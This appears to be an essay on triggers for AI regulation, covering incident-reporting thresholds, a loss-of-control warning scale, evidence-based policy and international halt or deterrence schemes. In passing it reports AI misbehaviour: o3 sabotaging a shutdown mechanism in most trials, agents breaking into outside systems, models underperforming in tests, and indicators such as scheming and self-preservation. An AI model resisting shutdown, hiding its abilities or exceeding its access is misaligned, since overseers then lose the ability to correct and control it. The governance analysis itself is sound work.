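The paper identifies four weaknesses in the design of current rules. One is that they require confirmed harm for dangers that develop where the developer can't see them. A developer may discover that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, but it can't track what that person does next. A hospital may later treat the victims without knowing about the conversation. If the duty to report depends on harm occurring, the developer may never learn that it had a duty to report.

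Gomez and colleagues count SB 53's deception clause as the only current trigger that does not require confirmed harm, though the EU code's five-day rule on cybersecurity breaches is arguably another. They also describe SB 53 as covering weight theft that damages property, but that wording comes from the law's section on whistleblowers. The reporting duty covers weight theft only when it causes death or bodily injury.

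They would allow escalation before harm when three conditions hold together:

- The intervention window is narrow.
- Severe and irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts.
- No single organisation can observe both the danger and the resulting harm.

The first and third are good reasons not to wait. The second is too strict a condition for a report alone and makes more sense for burdensome measures. In practice, their third criterion is less strict than these conditions suggest, because it requires escalating any leak of weights without a probability estimate, much as the World Health Organization's list does for smallpox.

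Another weakness is judging each incident alone. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 deepfakes an hour. Each image might rate a severity of 2 or 3, so rating them one at a time would never produce a 4. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents up. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

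Some thresholds are also hard to apply. To decide whether an incident has infringed fundamental rights under the EU AI Act, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what breaches each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is easy to apply but very high, so a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below it. DORA's thresholds lie in between and include incidents that affect more than 100,000 clients, last more than 24 hours or cause losses above €100,000.

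SB 53 uses the word "critical", which can take years to define. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had still not settled which incidents were "critical", according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

The remaining weakness is that reporting rules look for events with a beginning and an end. Some harms have neither.

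### A trigger for harm that never stops

About 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for serious mental-health problems, according to OpenAI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A rule triggered whenever such harm exists would be triggered constantly, and people would soon ignore it, but a rule that requires a distinct incident might never be triggered.

One proposal is to trigger intervention when a harm's rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally. Banks already monitor fraud this way. Some fraud is always occurring, and managers step in when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's "risk factors" and Anthropic's "disempowerment potential", for example, overlap but differ. Developers would then need to measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, as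 they do now. Only then could a regulator set a tolerance, such as a sudden spike above the baseline or a sustained rise.

If cases arise independently, a weekly count of 500,000 would typically vary by about 700 by chance, so a rise of 5,000 would stand out clearly. But even a larger rise could occur without any change in the product. A 10% increase in users would add 50,000 cases, and a more sensitive detector might do the same. The trigger therefore has to be based on cases per user, and developers have to keep the measuring method fixed or recalculate the old figures whenever it changes.

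If companies normally find four serious incidents involving AI agents a year, chance alone would produce eight or more in about one year out of twenty, so a doubling would be weak evidence that the problem is getting worse. Gomez and colleagues concede that regulators do not yet have enough recorded incidents to set reliable baselines.

A trigger based on change can miss a slow rise in harm if its baseline keeps moving. If a regulator compares each month with the one before and allows a 5% rise, a harm that grows by 2% a month never sets off the trigger, yet after a year it is 27% more common. Comparing with a fixed starting point, or adding up small rises as CUSUM does, would catch this. A trigger based on change also can't detect that harm was already too high when monitoring began, so regulators could add an absolute limit, as the Bank of England does when it requires firms to define how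 much disruption to an important service is intolerable.

### Warning levels and the evidence behind them

Reporting rules cover incidents, while the scale proposed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is meant to summarise the overall risk of losing control of AI. It draws on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

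| Level | What observers have found | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, testing or use | – |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests | Research |
| 2 | Several studies that agree on one indicator, or isolated incidents in use | Research or use |
| 3 | Similar incidents in different deployments, two or more indicators in one system, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated | Mainly use |
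| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm | Harm in use |
| 5 | Controls and corrections that no longer work, with harm at scale | Large-scale harm in use |

Research findings can therefore raise the level to 2, but anything much higher requires problems in real use. In one experiment that the paper cites, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, and that experiment alone would justify only level 1. Requiring problems in real use keeps artificial tests from raising the level too far, but it also means that the upper levels are reached only after those problems have begun. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the most serious levels events may move too fast for people to contain them.

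They do not say which level applies now. They published in February 2026, before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. Those incidents fit the description of level 3 well. Level 4 is harder to judge because its conditions are linked partly by "and/or", so it is unclear whether meeting one is enough. If it is, the measurable harm at Hugging Face would already qualify. If several must be met together, level 4 would not apply until incidents were widespread.

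This ambiguity matters less because the paper does not assign a response to each level. It offers the levels as thresholds for stronger measures, but they are not yet triggers. The paper also argues that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make the risk a security priority. That is a sensible standard for drawing up plans, and it does not require an incident to have happened.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

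These choices reflect an argument about what governments need to know before they regulate. In a 2024 essay, Bommasani and colleagues observed that researchers disagree deeply about the risks of AI, and argued that policy should rest on scientific understanding. They called for more research, more transparency from companies, better monitoring of harm, and a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a demonstrated capability or harm, with policy responses. The blueprint would be a kind of if-then commitment for governments, and would have the same appeal as other such commitments to people who disagree about the risk.

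Casper and colleagues replied that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies decide which results to disclose, researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on unprecedented harms. Requiring a high standard of proof therefore systematically neglects some risks. Casper and colleagues also noted that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

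The tobacco industry's history is a fair warning about motives but a weaker guide to AI's largest risks. By the mid-1960s, researchers had linked smoking to many deaths, so the industry was disputing strong evidence. Nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe, and some people who ask for more evidence are simply uncertain. The argument about biased evidence does not depend on anyone's motives and is more persuasive than the comparison with tobacco.

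The practical proposals overlap a good deal. Casper and colleagues list 15 regulatory goals that would help produce evidence, including incident reports, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. On that view, lawmakers can adopt an "evidence-based" policy before harm has been observed. The report's principle of "trust but verify" shaped SB 53.

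The *International AI Safety Report* calls the choice between acting early and waiting for strong proof the "evidence dilemma". Its 2025 edition pointed to two partial solutions. Governments and companies can agree on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The EU and California mostly take the first approach, and the MONITOR Act would take the second.

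Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argue that the law eases the dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. That is a good reason to begin with transparency, since a government can repeal a poor reporting rule more easily than it can reverse a catastrophe. It is also a good reason to drop the requirement of death or injury, because a trigger that ignores near misses yields very little evidence about emerging dangers. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The public cannot yet judge how much evidence the law has produced, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

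### Triggers between rival states

Because a national law cannot stop a project in another country, some researchers propose an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI development. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out the measures such a halt would need, such as tracking advanced chips and monitoring data centres. The trigger would be a breach of agreed limits, and inspectors could check compliance before anyone had built a dangerous system.

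Limits on what models can do would address the danger most directly, but they are hard to verify. A state can hide a model on a few machines, and a model may underperform in a test. Limits on computing power are easier to check because large data centres need many chips and a lot of electricity. Inspectors could combine the two by checking hardware to find large projects and then testing the capabilities of the models those projects produce.

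How strict the limits have to be depends on *breakout time*, a term from nuclear arms control. It is the time a state would need to reach a dangerous capability once it began to break the agreement. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. For AI, a rough version is:

breakout time ≈ computing operations needed / operations per day on the chips available

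Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. Training then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 289 days on 10,000 chips or 29 days on 100,000. If inspectors need 60 days to detect and confirm a violation, and other states need 30 more to respond, breakout time (here, the time training takes) has to exceed 90 days. Each state could then have at most about 32,000 such chips available to divert.

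Better algorithms would shorten this time without any visible change in the hardware. If they cut the computing needed to a third, the limit would have to fall to about 10,700 chips. An agreement would therefore need regular revision, based on forecasts of research that states might prefer to keep secret. Faster inspections that cut detection from 60 days to 15 would double the number of chips states could safely keep, which might make the agreement easier to accept.

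Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming dominance through AI, and that each could sabotage the other's project to prevent it. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". The measures escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. The threat is meant to discourage a race so that nobody has to carry it out.

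The plan has the advantage of not requiring rivals to trust each other or sign anything. But it needs a trigger that both sides understand, and critics object that "a bid for dominance" is not one. A rival could treat a very large data centre, a new model or the automation of AI research as a bid. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deterrence would need clearer red lines, placed early enough to leave time to respond. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, doubts that states could observe one another's progress reliably. They could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, which may not be visible from outside, or mistake an ordinary commercial data centre for a threat.

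Defenders reply that red lines in other kinds of deterrence have also been vague, and that states can clarify them through talks. Some vagueness may help, since a rival that knows the exact limit can work right up to it. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence only partly holds, because AI development proceeds in small steps, each of which may seem too minor to justify sabotage.

The two proposals also differ in who decides whether a state has gone too far. Under a halt agreement, inspectors from several countries could examine a suspected breach, and the accused state could open its data centres to clear itself. If states relied on threats of sabotage instead, each would decide alone, using secret intelligence about its rival. A state could also mistake an ordinary technical failure in a training run for covert sabotage and retaliate.
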